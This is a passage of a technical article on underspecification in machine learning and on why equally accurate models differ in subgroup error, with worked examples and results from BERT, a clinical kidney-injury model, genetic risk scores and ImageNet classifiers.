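# Underspecification in machine learning models and unexplained differences in error between subgroups

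## What underspecification means in predictive modelling

A machine learning pipeline, the whole procedure that turns training data into a validated model, is underspecified when it can return many different models that score about equally well on test data kept out of training. These models may still differ in what they have learned. An average score does not show these differences, but they can affect performance on images from an unfamiliar camera, for example, or in a small group of patients. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) gives this definition and reports examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

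An experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows how differently such models can behave. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. On test sentences from the same source as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The runs differed much more on a separate test set whose examples require some grasp of syntax. In one kind of example, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The worst run got none of these right and the best got 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best run handled the distinction poorly, but no one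 could have told from the ordinary test scores that another run would fail every time. A later analysis of the same models, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes one group of runs that used syntactic features and another that relied on something close to a list of the words present, regardless of order.

### Predictors, risk and the equally accurate set

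A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, such as a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a prediction f(x), such as "malignant". A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) expresses as a number how far the prediction is from the true label y; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss over the distribution P that produced the training data:

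R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. Developers can't compute it exactly because they don't know P, so they estimate it as the average loss on a randomly chosen, held-out part of the data. The pipeline includes everything that affects which predictor is produced: the class of functions F, the optimiser and its settings, the random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data) and the held-out test. Because D'Amour and colleagues count validation as part of the pipeline, a developer can make a pipeline less underspecified by adding a stricter test, without changing the training.

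Two models rarely have exactly the same risk, so the definition needs a tolerance ε, the largest difference at which they still count as equal. If R* is the lowest risk that any function in F attains, the equally accurate set is

{ f in F : R(f) ≤ R* + ε }.

Most of the literature calls this the Rashomon set. Working definitions replace R*, a theoretical quantity, with a measurable one. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) includes every model whose error on a test set is at most ε higher than that of a reference model with satisfactory performance. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) instead compare models with the training error of a baseline classifier, normally the best-fitting one. They recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably contains the model that would perform best in deployment.

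Marx and colleagues also give an example with 100 points and two yes-or-no features, with 25 points for each combination. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all four combinations right. Four different linear classifiers each get three right, so each has an error rate of 25%, the lowest a linear classifier can reach.

| Classifier | Error: neither feature | Error: second only | Error: first only | Error: both features | Error: all points |
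|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| C | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| D | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

All four classifiers belong to the equally accurate set even at a tolerance of zero, so overall accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them. However, classifier A misclassifies all 25 points that have both features, while the other three classify them all correctly.

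The set of equally accurate models can be larger than the set a pipeline returns in practice. It may contain models that a given optimiser never reaches, and a deterministic solver may return the same model every time. Repeated runs then agree because of the solver's conventions, even though the data support the other models equally well.

### More unknowns than equations

The 2020 preprint of *Underspecification Presents Challenges* compares the problem to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, (3, 7) and (9, 1) both solve a + b = 10, as does every other point on the same line. The solution a search program finds depends on where the search starts. Checking that the sum is 10 does not show whether a is 3 or 9, which matters only if someone needs the value of a as well as the sum.

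The training data and the held-out test constrain a predictive model's weights as equations constrain unknowns. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, which is harmless. Underspecification occurs when settings that compute different functions still satisfy the same test.

The preprint illustrates this with an epidemic model. In the standard model, infected people transmit the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this rate. For example, growth of 0.2 a day fits both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.3 with D = 10. The two versions match in the early weeks, but at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected at once if the illness lasts five days and about 30% if it lasts ten. Testing the two versions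 on held-out early case counts would not distinguish them, since those counts depend on the same growth rate.

### Overfitting, misspecification and structural failure

An overfitted model does well on its training data and worse on held-out data, because it has learned chance patterns in the training sample. An underfitted model does badly on both, usually because its class of functions is too simple or because training stopped too soon. Testing on held-out data exposes either fault. Underspecification can be present even when the held-out score is excellent, and a larger test set from the same source will not reveal it.

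In statistics, misspecification is a fault in the form of the model. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of errors in psychology and machine learning, describes a misspecified model as one that fails to capture the true causal structure or the functional form of the relationships between variables. A model can be misspecified, underspecified or both. The epidemic model above has the correct form by assumption, but early data still leave it underspecified. A straight line fitted to plentiful data from a curve is misspecified but not underspecified, because least squares picks out a single best line. Marx's linear classifiers have both problems, since no line can represent the rule and four lines have equal error.

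Structural failure is harder to tell apart from underspecification, because both can produce a model that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in every setting where the model must work. In the standard example, from dermatology, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a neural network approved as a medical device for the European market on images of 130 skin lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas). The researchers photographed each lesion with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Without ink, the network correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles. With ink, it cleared 45.8%, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the marks out of the pictures, it cleared 97.2%.

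The study suggests that the network may have learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer because marks were more common on the melanomas in the training images. The preprint adds a reason why this could be a structural failure. A doctor who marks a lesion may know things about the patient that the picture does not show, so the ink carries real information about the diagnosis. The best predictor for those training images would then have to use the ink, and every model that ignored it would score worse on held-out images from the same source. Training again with a new seed would not help, so a developer would have to change the data or the input, as the researchers did by cropping.

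Under underspecification, by contrast, some models that ignore the shortcut are just as accurate on held-out data, but the pipeline fails to select them. It is unclear which of the two descriptions fits the skin-lesion network. The study examined only one network, and deciding between the descriptions would require evidence on whether a network that ignored ink could have scored as well on the original training distribution.

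### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

Statisticians knew long before deep learning that data can support several models about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest illustration is choosing the best five-variable regression from 30 variables. There are about 140,000 candidates, and many will typically come within 1% of the lowest error. Of his three example equations, two share one variable and there is no other overlap. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Breiman was concerned with explanation, because a scientist who identifies the important variables from one good model would have identified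 different ones from another. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, likewise concludes that modellers cannot determine which model generated the data.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun shifted the focus from explanations to the people affected by predictions. Two models can weigh the features differently and still agree about every person in the data, in which case the Rashomon effect has no practical consequence for those people. They use "predictive multiplicity" to mean that equally good models disagree about individuals. They measure it by ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model, and discrepancy, the largest share whose prediction would change if the developer switched to a single competing model. In the COMPAS data, records that the news organisation ProPublica used to study the prediction of reoffending,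 they found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of over 17% among linear models within 1% of the best accuracy.

D'Amour, Heller and their colleagues introduced the term "underspecification" for this problem in 2020, shifting attention to the pipeline and what its users expect of it. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, a hospital may want a classifier that works on next year's camera, but a pipeline that checks only average accuracy on this year's images does not enforce that requirement. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) says he noticed only after finishing the project that Breiman had already run a small version of the experiment.

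The meaning of "underspecification" is not fully settled. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term only for data that contain too little information, and lists random seeds as a separate source of multiplicity. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), on medical imaging, models it as the variation in scores between seeds. The 2022 definition covers both uses because it concerns what a pipeline can return, whatever the reason.

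### Subgroups and stress tests

A subgroup, also called a segment or slice, is any part of the data with a shared property, such as a skin type, a hospital, an age range or a kind of sentence. The error of a model f in subgroup g, written R_g(f), is its expected loss on members of g. Overall risk is the average of these subgroup errors weighted by subgroup size, provided the subgroups do not overlap and together cover the data. Segment-level error analysis measures R_g(f) for each subgroup and compares the results, whereas ordinary validation reports only the average.

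A stress test evaluates some required behaviour that average held-out performance does not check. The preprint distinguishes three kinds. A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some property, such as skin type, and compares performance across the parts. A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, such as blurred pictures or pictures from a new camera when testing an image classifier. The syntax test for BERT was a shifted test, although its results also vary by type of sentence. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input that should not matter, such as the gender of a pronoun, and records whether the prediction changes. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study in prostate cancer, uses another check. It looks for models whose predicted risk sometimes falls as a clinical measurement increases, when it should only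 rise.

### Two meanings of variance

When people speak of unexplained variance in subgroup error, they may mean either of two quantities. One belongs to a single model and describes how its error differs from subgroup to subgroup. If p_g is the share of the data in subgroup g, this between-subgroup variance is

Σ p_g (R_g(f) − R(f))², summed over all subgroups g.

The other is how a single subgroup's error differs from model to model. For runs of one pipeline, it is the run-to-run variance, which is the variance of R_g(f) over runs with g held fixed. In the table of four classifiers, each row shows how one model's error differs between subgroups, and each column shows how one subgroup's error differs between equally accurate models.

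Between-subgroup variance and run-to-run variance are both large in that table, but they don't always occur together. Suppose that two subgroups are the same size and that every run of a pipeline has 10% error in one and 30% in the other. The between-subgroup variance is considerable and the run-to-run variance is zero. Harder cases or noisier labels in the worse-off subgroup might explain this stable gap. Now suppose that half the runs have errors of 10% and 30% and the other half have 30% and 10%. Each run has the same overall error and between-subgroup variance as before, but the seed determines which subgroup is worse off, and the average gap disappears over many runs. D'Amour and Heller report less extreme variation of this general sort across seeds for skin types in a dermatology pipeline whose overall accuracy was stable.

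Only the second pipeline shows underspecification in its subgroup errors. An auditor with a single trained model sees only one row of the table, so they cannot tell whether every run would reproduce the gap between subgroups or a different seed would reverse it.

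## How training settles on arbitrary features

When several models fit the data equally well, something other than the data determines which one a training run returns. We can trace this process from start to finish in a model with only two weights.

### Two nearly identical features

Suppose the target is y = x1 + noise, where x1 and the noise each have variance 1. A second feature, x2, has no effect of its own on y. It equals x1 in 98% of cases and is independent of x1 in the other 2%, again with variance 1. For example, x2 might be a copy of a measurement in a second database, where 2% of the entries belong to the wrong patient. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. Gradient descent adjusts the two weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average squared error fastest.

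If the data contained only the 98%, the prediction would depend only on the sum of the weights, and each step would change both weights by the same amount. Training would bring the sum to 1 without changing the difference between the weights. Weights that start at (0, 0) would end at (0.5, 0.5), while (0.8, −0.2) would end at (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.8) at (0, 1). These three models make identical predictions for the 98%, although one doesn't use x2 and another doesn't use x1, the only feature that affects y.

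The remaining 2% favour (1, 0), but only weakly. Let s be the distance of the sum w1 + w2 from 1, and d the distance of the difference w1 − w2 from 1. Over all the data, the average squared error is

1 + ½(1.98 s² + 0.02 d²).

The values 1.98 and 0.02 are the curvatures of the error in the two directions, and gradient descent corrects each direction at a speed proportional to its curvature. The correction based on the 2% is therefore about 99 times slower than the main fit. With a step size of 0.1 on half the squared error, each step removes 19.8% of s and 0.2% of d. The table shows the three runs after 30 steps on all the data.

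| Starting weights | End point on the 98% alone | After 30 steps on all data | Squared error, all data | Squared error, the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, −0.2) | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.53, 0.47) | 1.01 | 1.44 |
| (−0.2, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.06, 0.94) | 1.04 | 2.77 |

For the run that started at (0, 0), the first step reduced the average error by about 0.35. By step 30, each further step reduced it by less than 0.00004. Many pipelines use early stopping, which would end training at this point because held-out error is no longer falling noticeably. Halving the remaining error in the difference would take almost 350 more steps. With unlimited data and time, all three runs would reach (1, 0).

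Once the weights sum to 1, the model puts weight w on x2 and 1 − w on x1. In the 2% of the data where x1 and x2 differ, this adds an error of w(x1 − x2) to the prediction. That error has variance 2w², so the squared error is 1 + 2w² in the 2% and 1 + 0.04w² over all the data. At w = 0.5, these are 1.50 and 1.01, compared with 1.00 in both for the best possible model. The best model for the training distribution ignores x2, so the higher error in the 2% is not a structural failure.

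### Starting values, data order and stopping time

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted the transmission rate β and the infectious period D to the early infections by gradient descent, changing only the starting value of D. Early case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, so the search settled on different pairs of β and D depending on where it began. These pairs fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Drawing the starting values from a different distribution also changed the distribution of forecasts. The spread of forecasts over many random starts therefore partly reflects how the modeller chose the starts, so forecasters can't treat it as the uncertainty about the epidemic.

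A neural network with more weights than training examples has many ways to change its weights without changing its fit to the training data. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the second layer. When many settings of the second layer fit the training data exactly, gradient descent from zero arrives at the one with the smallest weights. In the limit of very large networks, two random draws of the first layer give models with the same held-out error whose predictions are nearly as unrelated as they can be. For any one of these models, there is a small shift that, when added to every input, roughly triples its error but hardly affects a model from another draw. D'Amour and colleagues chose the shift to do the most damage, so the result shows that such weaknesses exist and depend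 on the draw, but not how often they would affect a deployed model.

The order of the training data can matter too, at least when the pipeline updates the weights after every example or small batch. In the two-feature model, an example with x1 = x2 moves both weights equally, so only the rare examples in which the features disagree can change the difference between the weights. One pass over 1,000 examples contains about 20 of these, each with its own noise. Any that would have come after training stops have no influence, and if the step size shrinks during training, as it does in many pipelines, early ones have more influence than late ones.

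Most experiments do not separate the effects of initial weights, data order and stopping time. A new random seed commonly changes both the initial weights and the data order. None of the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues isolates data order or stopping time, so their results show only how much several such choices together can change a model.

### The tendency towards simple features

The two features in the worked example were equally easy to learn. In image or text data, one feature is often much easier, and training then tends to favour it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this tendency precise by counting how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from one feature alone. The fewer pieces it needs, the simpler the feature. The paper's example is a classifier that separates white swans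 from bears. A nearly straight boundary based on colour gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears. A more complicated boundary based on shape could get almost all the pictures right.

Their main experiments used artificial data with 50 features, each sufficient on its own for perfect accuracy. On one feature, a single threshold separated the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took a boundary with four pieces. They tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 made essentially no difference. The result held for several architectures and optimisers, and for images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, where the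 networks used only the digit.

Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature less reliable, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy while the banded features still allowed 100%. Networks continued to rely on the simple feature, so training failed to find a more accurate model that the network could have represented. A preference for simplicity can therefore decide between equally accurate models and, when it is strong enough, also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data.

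The evidence for such an extreme preference comes largely from constructed data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out that earlier work used partly synthetic datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They defined the term and established the tendency for networks with one hidden layer, but how strong it is in deeper networks on natural data remains open.

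When the easy feature is a shortcut, researchers call the result shortcut learning. D'Amour and colleagues credit *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with observing that the optimiser can make some solutions easier to reach than others. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a bias towards simplicity can harm a group whose examples are more complex for the model, even when the training data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. A gap with this cause would probably appear in every training run.

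### When runs agree and when they scatter

The two-feature model can produce both outcomes if it instead predicts u1²·x1 + u2²·x2, so that each weight is the square of a trainable parameter. This imitates a two-layer network, where a feature's influence is a product of weights. Each parameter now grows in proportion to its size, so a small difference in starting values grows during training and determines which feature dominates. When the model trains on the 98% alone, with small steps, the ratio of u1 to u2 stays constant. A run that starts with the parameters at (0.02, 0.01) ends with a weight of 0.8 on x1 and 0.2 on x2. If it starts at (0.01, 0.02), it ends with the weights reversed.

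Multiplying every value of x2 by three, for instance by changing its units, makes the parameter for x2 grow three times as fast in proportion to its size. From either start, x2 then supplies more than 99% of the prediction. Random starts lead runs to rely on different features when two features produce similarly strong corrections early in training, but if one feature produces much stronger corrections, all the runs come to rely on it, whether or not it is the right one.

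*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) reports both patterns. For the first, the researchers used images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house-number digit, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Every tile predicted the label perfectly in the training data. In each of four test sets, only one tile still predicted the label, so a model's accuracy across the sets showed which tile it used. Standard training gave 99.8% accuracy on the handwritten digits and about 50%, no better than chance, on the other three. When the researchers trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features, the best models reached 91% on house numbers, 81% on clothing and 67% on vehicles, after a further round of training. Picking out those models required labelled examples from the test conditions.

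Repeated standard training would not have revealed these alternatives, though they were not all equally accurate. Even a network trained directly on the vehicle tile reached only 69% accuracy, so a model of this size that used only that tile would have scored far below one that used the handwritten digits. The models that came close in accuracy combined the digits with other tiles. Shah's banded features are a clearer example, because each could support perfect accuracy, yet models from standard training used none of the 49.

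Teney and colleagues studied the scattered pattern in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals in which the task is to recognise tumours. In the benchmark's original experiments, the same network trained with 10 different seeds varied widely in accuracy at hospitals outside the training data. Teney and colleagues took one of those networks, froze everything except its final layer and retrained that layer with different seeds. Accuracy at the test hospitals stayed at 68.4%, with a variation of only 0.1 points. In this pipeline, the seed therefore affected accuracy through the internal features the network learned, and retraining only the final layer would have hidden that effect. When the final layers were pushed towards different features, the best of 12 models reached about 82%, again selected using labelled images from the new hospitals.

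Models trained by the same pipeline can agree on one association but differ on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 20 versions of word2vec, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers, on the same text with different random seeds. All scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on word analogies. Every version strongly associated words with gender, but on three tests of associations with race, the seed often determined whether the association was statistically significant.

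### Interchangeable genetic variants

A genetic risk score adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so they are correlated, much like x1 and x2. One variant may influence the trait while another is only inherited along with it, and the association between the two can be weaker in a population with a different ancestry. Developers usually sort the variants into clusters and keep one from each.

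D'Amour and colleagues tested how much this choice matters for predicting pressure inside the eye, using the UK Biobank, a large British health database. They found 4,054 genetic variants associated with eye pressure, in 129 clusters, and built 1,000 scores, each using one variant from every cluster. A standard program picked the variants for one score, and the researchers picked those for the other 999 at random. They fitted linear models to data from 82,309 people they classified as British from their genetic data, then tested the models on 9,662 other British people and 14,898 people outside that group.

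The scores performed about equally well on the British test set but varied much more on the non-British one. The non-British set was larger, so a shortage of test cases does not explain the wider spread. The Spearman rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Knowing which score did best on British data would therefore have revealed little about its rank on non-British data. The standard program's score did slightly better than the random choices on British data and no better on non-British data. The researchers varied the input features deliberately, so the spread reflects differences among scores that were about equally accurate on British data, not differences between repeated runs of the standard program.

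### Gender and occupation in BERT

D'Amour and colleagues used random seeds to study the language model BERT. They trained its largest published version, with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times on general text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times on each of two tasks, which gave 100 models per task.

In the first task, the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. For many occupations, the researchers compared how similar the model rated "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" to a sentence such as "a doctor is walking". They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while the models' agreement with human similarity ratings stayed between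 0.87 and 0.90. In the second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, and the correlation with the labour statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed varied the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

Task performance hardly predicted how strongly a model linked gender to occupation, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. A developer could therefore have chosen a model with a weaker link without losing much accuracy. However, even the weakest link was well above zero, so every model seems to have had the association to some extent, with the seeds affecting its strength. Part of the variation came from the first stage of training, since models fine-tuned from the same starting network tended to be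 similar, especially on pronouns. A company that fine-tunes a published model many times would see only the variation from fine-tuning.

### Time of day and laboratory orders in a kidney model

The most detailed of these experiments used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent network, which processes events in sequence. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on a measure of predictive performance.

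Such a model could use hospital routine as a shortcut. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine, a substance in the blood, and most patients have it measured in a routine morning panel. A sample taken later in the day more often comes from a patient doctors are already watching closely. In these records, kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, at 2.2% to 2.4%. Among records with a creatinine sample, though, the rate was 5.4% between 6 a.m. and noon and 9.2% between 6 p.m. and midnight. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it help to predict the diagnosis, but these patterns might not hold at a hospital that organises its rounds differently.

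The researchers changed the recorded time of day in the test data, and in a second version also removed blood tests outside a basic panel. Performance fell and the gap between models widened. For records from midnight to 6 a.m., the best and worst models were 1.21 points apart on the original data, 1.64 after the time shift and 1.96 after both changes. The increase is modest, but average scores do not show how the models differ on individual patients. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon and removed the extra tests, two models that differed only in their random seed raised 394 and 764 new alarms, only 103 of which were common to both.

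In a preliminary experiment, a version retrained without the time of day scored 36.8, slightly above the best of the original 15, so the timestamp was not necessary for accuracy. But a separate classifier could still recover the time of day from the new model's internal state 85% of the time, because other features, such as which tests appear together, carry the same information. Removing a feature therefore does not guarantee that a model stops using the information it contained.

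### Whether feature attributions repeat across runs

Developers often look for this kind of dependence with feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. If equally accurate runs use different features, their attributions should differ. In the two-feature model, the weights (1, 0) put all the importance on x1 and the weights (0, 1) put it all on x2.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no method can simultaneously report the true order for each model, give the same order after every retraining, and always put one feature ahead of the other. They also derive how boosted decision trees, which add small trees one after another, come to favour one of two correlated features. The feature that the first tree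 happens to use absorbs most of the signal they share, leaving little for later trees to find in the other. Under the paper's assumptions, the favoured feature ends up 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9 that is a factor of about 5, although the formula needed an empirical correction to match measured values. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable by their criterion. A computer proof checker has verified the theorems, but not that ordinary pipelines meet the assumptions. The survey figure comes from three independent researchers and needs confirmation by others.

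*RoSHAP* (2026) likewise reports that attribution values and rankings can change substantially with the seed, the split between training and test data, or the fitting procedure. But such changes don't necessarily come from the model. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, estimates a feature's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it, averaged over combinations of the other features. Because a model needs a value for every input, SHAP fills in the absent features from a sample of background data, so a new sample can change the explanation even when the model stays the same.

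*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement between explanations from two sources, retraining the model and rerunning the explainer. The researchers retrained the model with different seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then kept one trained model and changed the explainer's background sample. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, which have 392 and 988 records, while the explainer caused more on the two large ones, which have about 45,000 records each. On one of the large datasets, which concerns consumer credit, the researchers explained the same neural network repeatedly with an improved sampling method. The most important feature still changed in 32% of comparisons between two explanations of the same prediction.

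The separation is not perfect, because SHAP can also choose at random which combinations of features to try, and the researchers could not always control that choice. With their main version of SHAP, this should mainly affect the dataset with 988 records, whose 16 features give 65,536 combinations. The limit is 1,024, which covers every combination in the other three datasets. An analyst who retrains a model on a large dataset and sees a new top feature still can't conclude that the model has changed what it relies on. Explaining the original model several times would show how much the explanation varies when the model stays the same.

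SHAP always gives the same explanation of the same logistic regression model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses SHAP to explain logistic regression models fitted with different degrees of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, so differences between the explanations come from the models. LIME, an alternative method, randomly perturbs the input, so its explanations vary somewhat even when the model is the same.

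Attributions can also be stable when researchers summarise them more coarsely. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares image models using correlations between the attributions of whole image regions. Across training seeds, two of its three kinds of correlation were highly stable for both networks tested, and the third was somewhat less stable. The importance of individual pixels may change between runs while the broad areas that matter stay the same.

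If a model uses one of two features instead of the other, its predictions change only in cases where the features differ, such as the 2% in the worked example.

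## Why subgroup error can vary while overall accuracy stays the same

In the example with two nearly identical features, runs with almost the same average error had very different errors in the 2% of cases where the features diverge. The average hardly moved because a change in error on 2% of cases changes the overall average by only one-fiftieth as much.

### How far a subgroup's error can move

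Take a subgroup g that makes up a share p of the data, and treat all the remaining cases as one other group. If Δ stands for a second model's error minus a first model's, then

Δ_overall = p·Δ_g + (1 − p)·Δ_rest.

If the two models have the same error outside the subgroup, Δ_rest is zero and Δ_g equals Δ_overall/p. Two models in the same equally accurate set differ in overall error by at most the tolerance ε, so their errors in the subgroup can then differ by as much as ε/p. If the subgroup makes up 4% of cases and the tolerance is 0.5 percentage points, that is 12.5 percentage points. In a test set of 10,000 cases, a difference of 0.5 points is 50 mistakes, all of which could fall among the 400 cases in the subgroup.

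The difference can be larger if the second model does better outside the subgroup. Suppose it makes 48 fewer mistakes among the other 9,600 cases, an improvement of 0.5 points. It can then make 98 more mistakes in the subgroup and still make only 50 more in total, so its subgroup error is 24.5 points higher. The table gives the same calculation for other subgroup shares, with the same 0.5-point tolerance.

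| Subgroup's share of the data | Largest difference if the rest stays the same | Largest difference if the rest improves by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 1.5 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 4% | 12.5 points | 24.5 points |
| 1% | 50 points | 99.5 points |

Subgroup error can vary less than the table suggests when a model is very accurate overall. The model's mistakes in a subgroup can't outnumber its mistakes overall, so R_g(f) is at most R(f)/p. If a model is wrong in 0.2% of all cases, its error in a subgroup that makes up 4% of cases can't exceed 5%.

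These figures are upper limits, and trained models may never come near them. They also apply only to subgroups that appear in the held-out data. The limit ε/p grows as p shrinks, and the overall score sets no limit for a camera or hospital that contributed no test cases. Several of the largest differences that researchers have measured come from conditions missing from the held-out data.

### Disagreement and difference in error

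Two models can have different error rates in a subgroup only if they give different answers for some of its members. Let D_g be the share of the subgroup on which they disagree. It has three parts: a, where only the first model is right; b, where only the second is right; and c, where both are wrong but give different answers. Cases on which the models agree add equally to both error rates, so they cancel, and

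R_g(f₂) − R_g(f₁) = a − b.

The size of a − b can't exceed a + b, and a + b can't exceed D_g, so the difference in error is never larger than the rate of disagreement.

Two models can disagree about many members of a subgroup and still have the same error rate on it. Imagine a subgroup of 100 patients, each with one of two possible diagnoses, in which one model misdiagnoses patients 1 to 20 and another misdiagnoses patients 21 to 40. Both models have an error rate of 20%, but they disagree about 40 patients, and the choice of model determines whether each of those patients is diagnosed correctly. If the second model had made no mistakes, the models would have disagreed about only 20 patients, but their error rates would have differed by 20 percentage points.

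Close agreement between two models' predictions therefore gives a stronger assurance of similar subgroup error than equal accuracy does. In the example with 10,000 cases, the difference of 24.5 points requires at least 98 + 48 = 146 disagreements. If two models disagree on only 50 of the 10,000 cases, their error rates in the 4% subgroup can't differ by more than 12.5 points. Counting disagreements also requires no labels, so a developer can do it on new data that hasn't been labeled.

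### Corrupted and unfamiliar photographs

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single version already trained on about 300 million images. For these copies, they varied the seed and how they initialized the new layer's weights.

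They then tested both sets of models on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial corruptions and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
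| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A developer could not have avoided the weaker runs by choosing the one with the highest accuracy on ordinary images, because that accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on each type of corruption, and the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero. The choice of run mattered little for images with changed brightness.

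BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its runs varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with reduced contrast. The difference on low-contrast images may be partly a floor effect, since ResNet-50 recognised only 9% of them, which left its runs little room to differ.

Results on ObjectNet show why disagreement between models is a poor substitute for a measured difference in error. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on an average of about 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy across runs on ObjectNet was only 0.2 percentage points, so most pairs of runs had nearly the same error rate. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, two models can easily choose different wrong answers for the same picture, and cases where only one model is right can cancel out. The small spread in accuracy on ObjectNet was still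 wider than randomly scattered mistakes would normally produce (p = 0.002), while the spread on ordinary ImageNet could easily be due to chance (p = 0.203).

### New cameras and new hospitals

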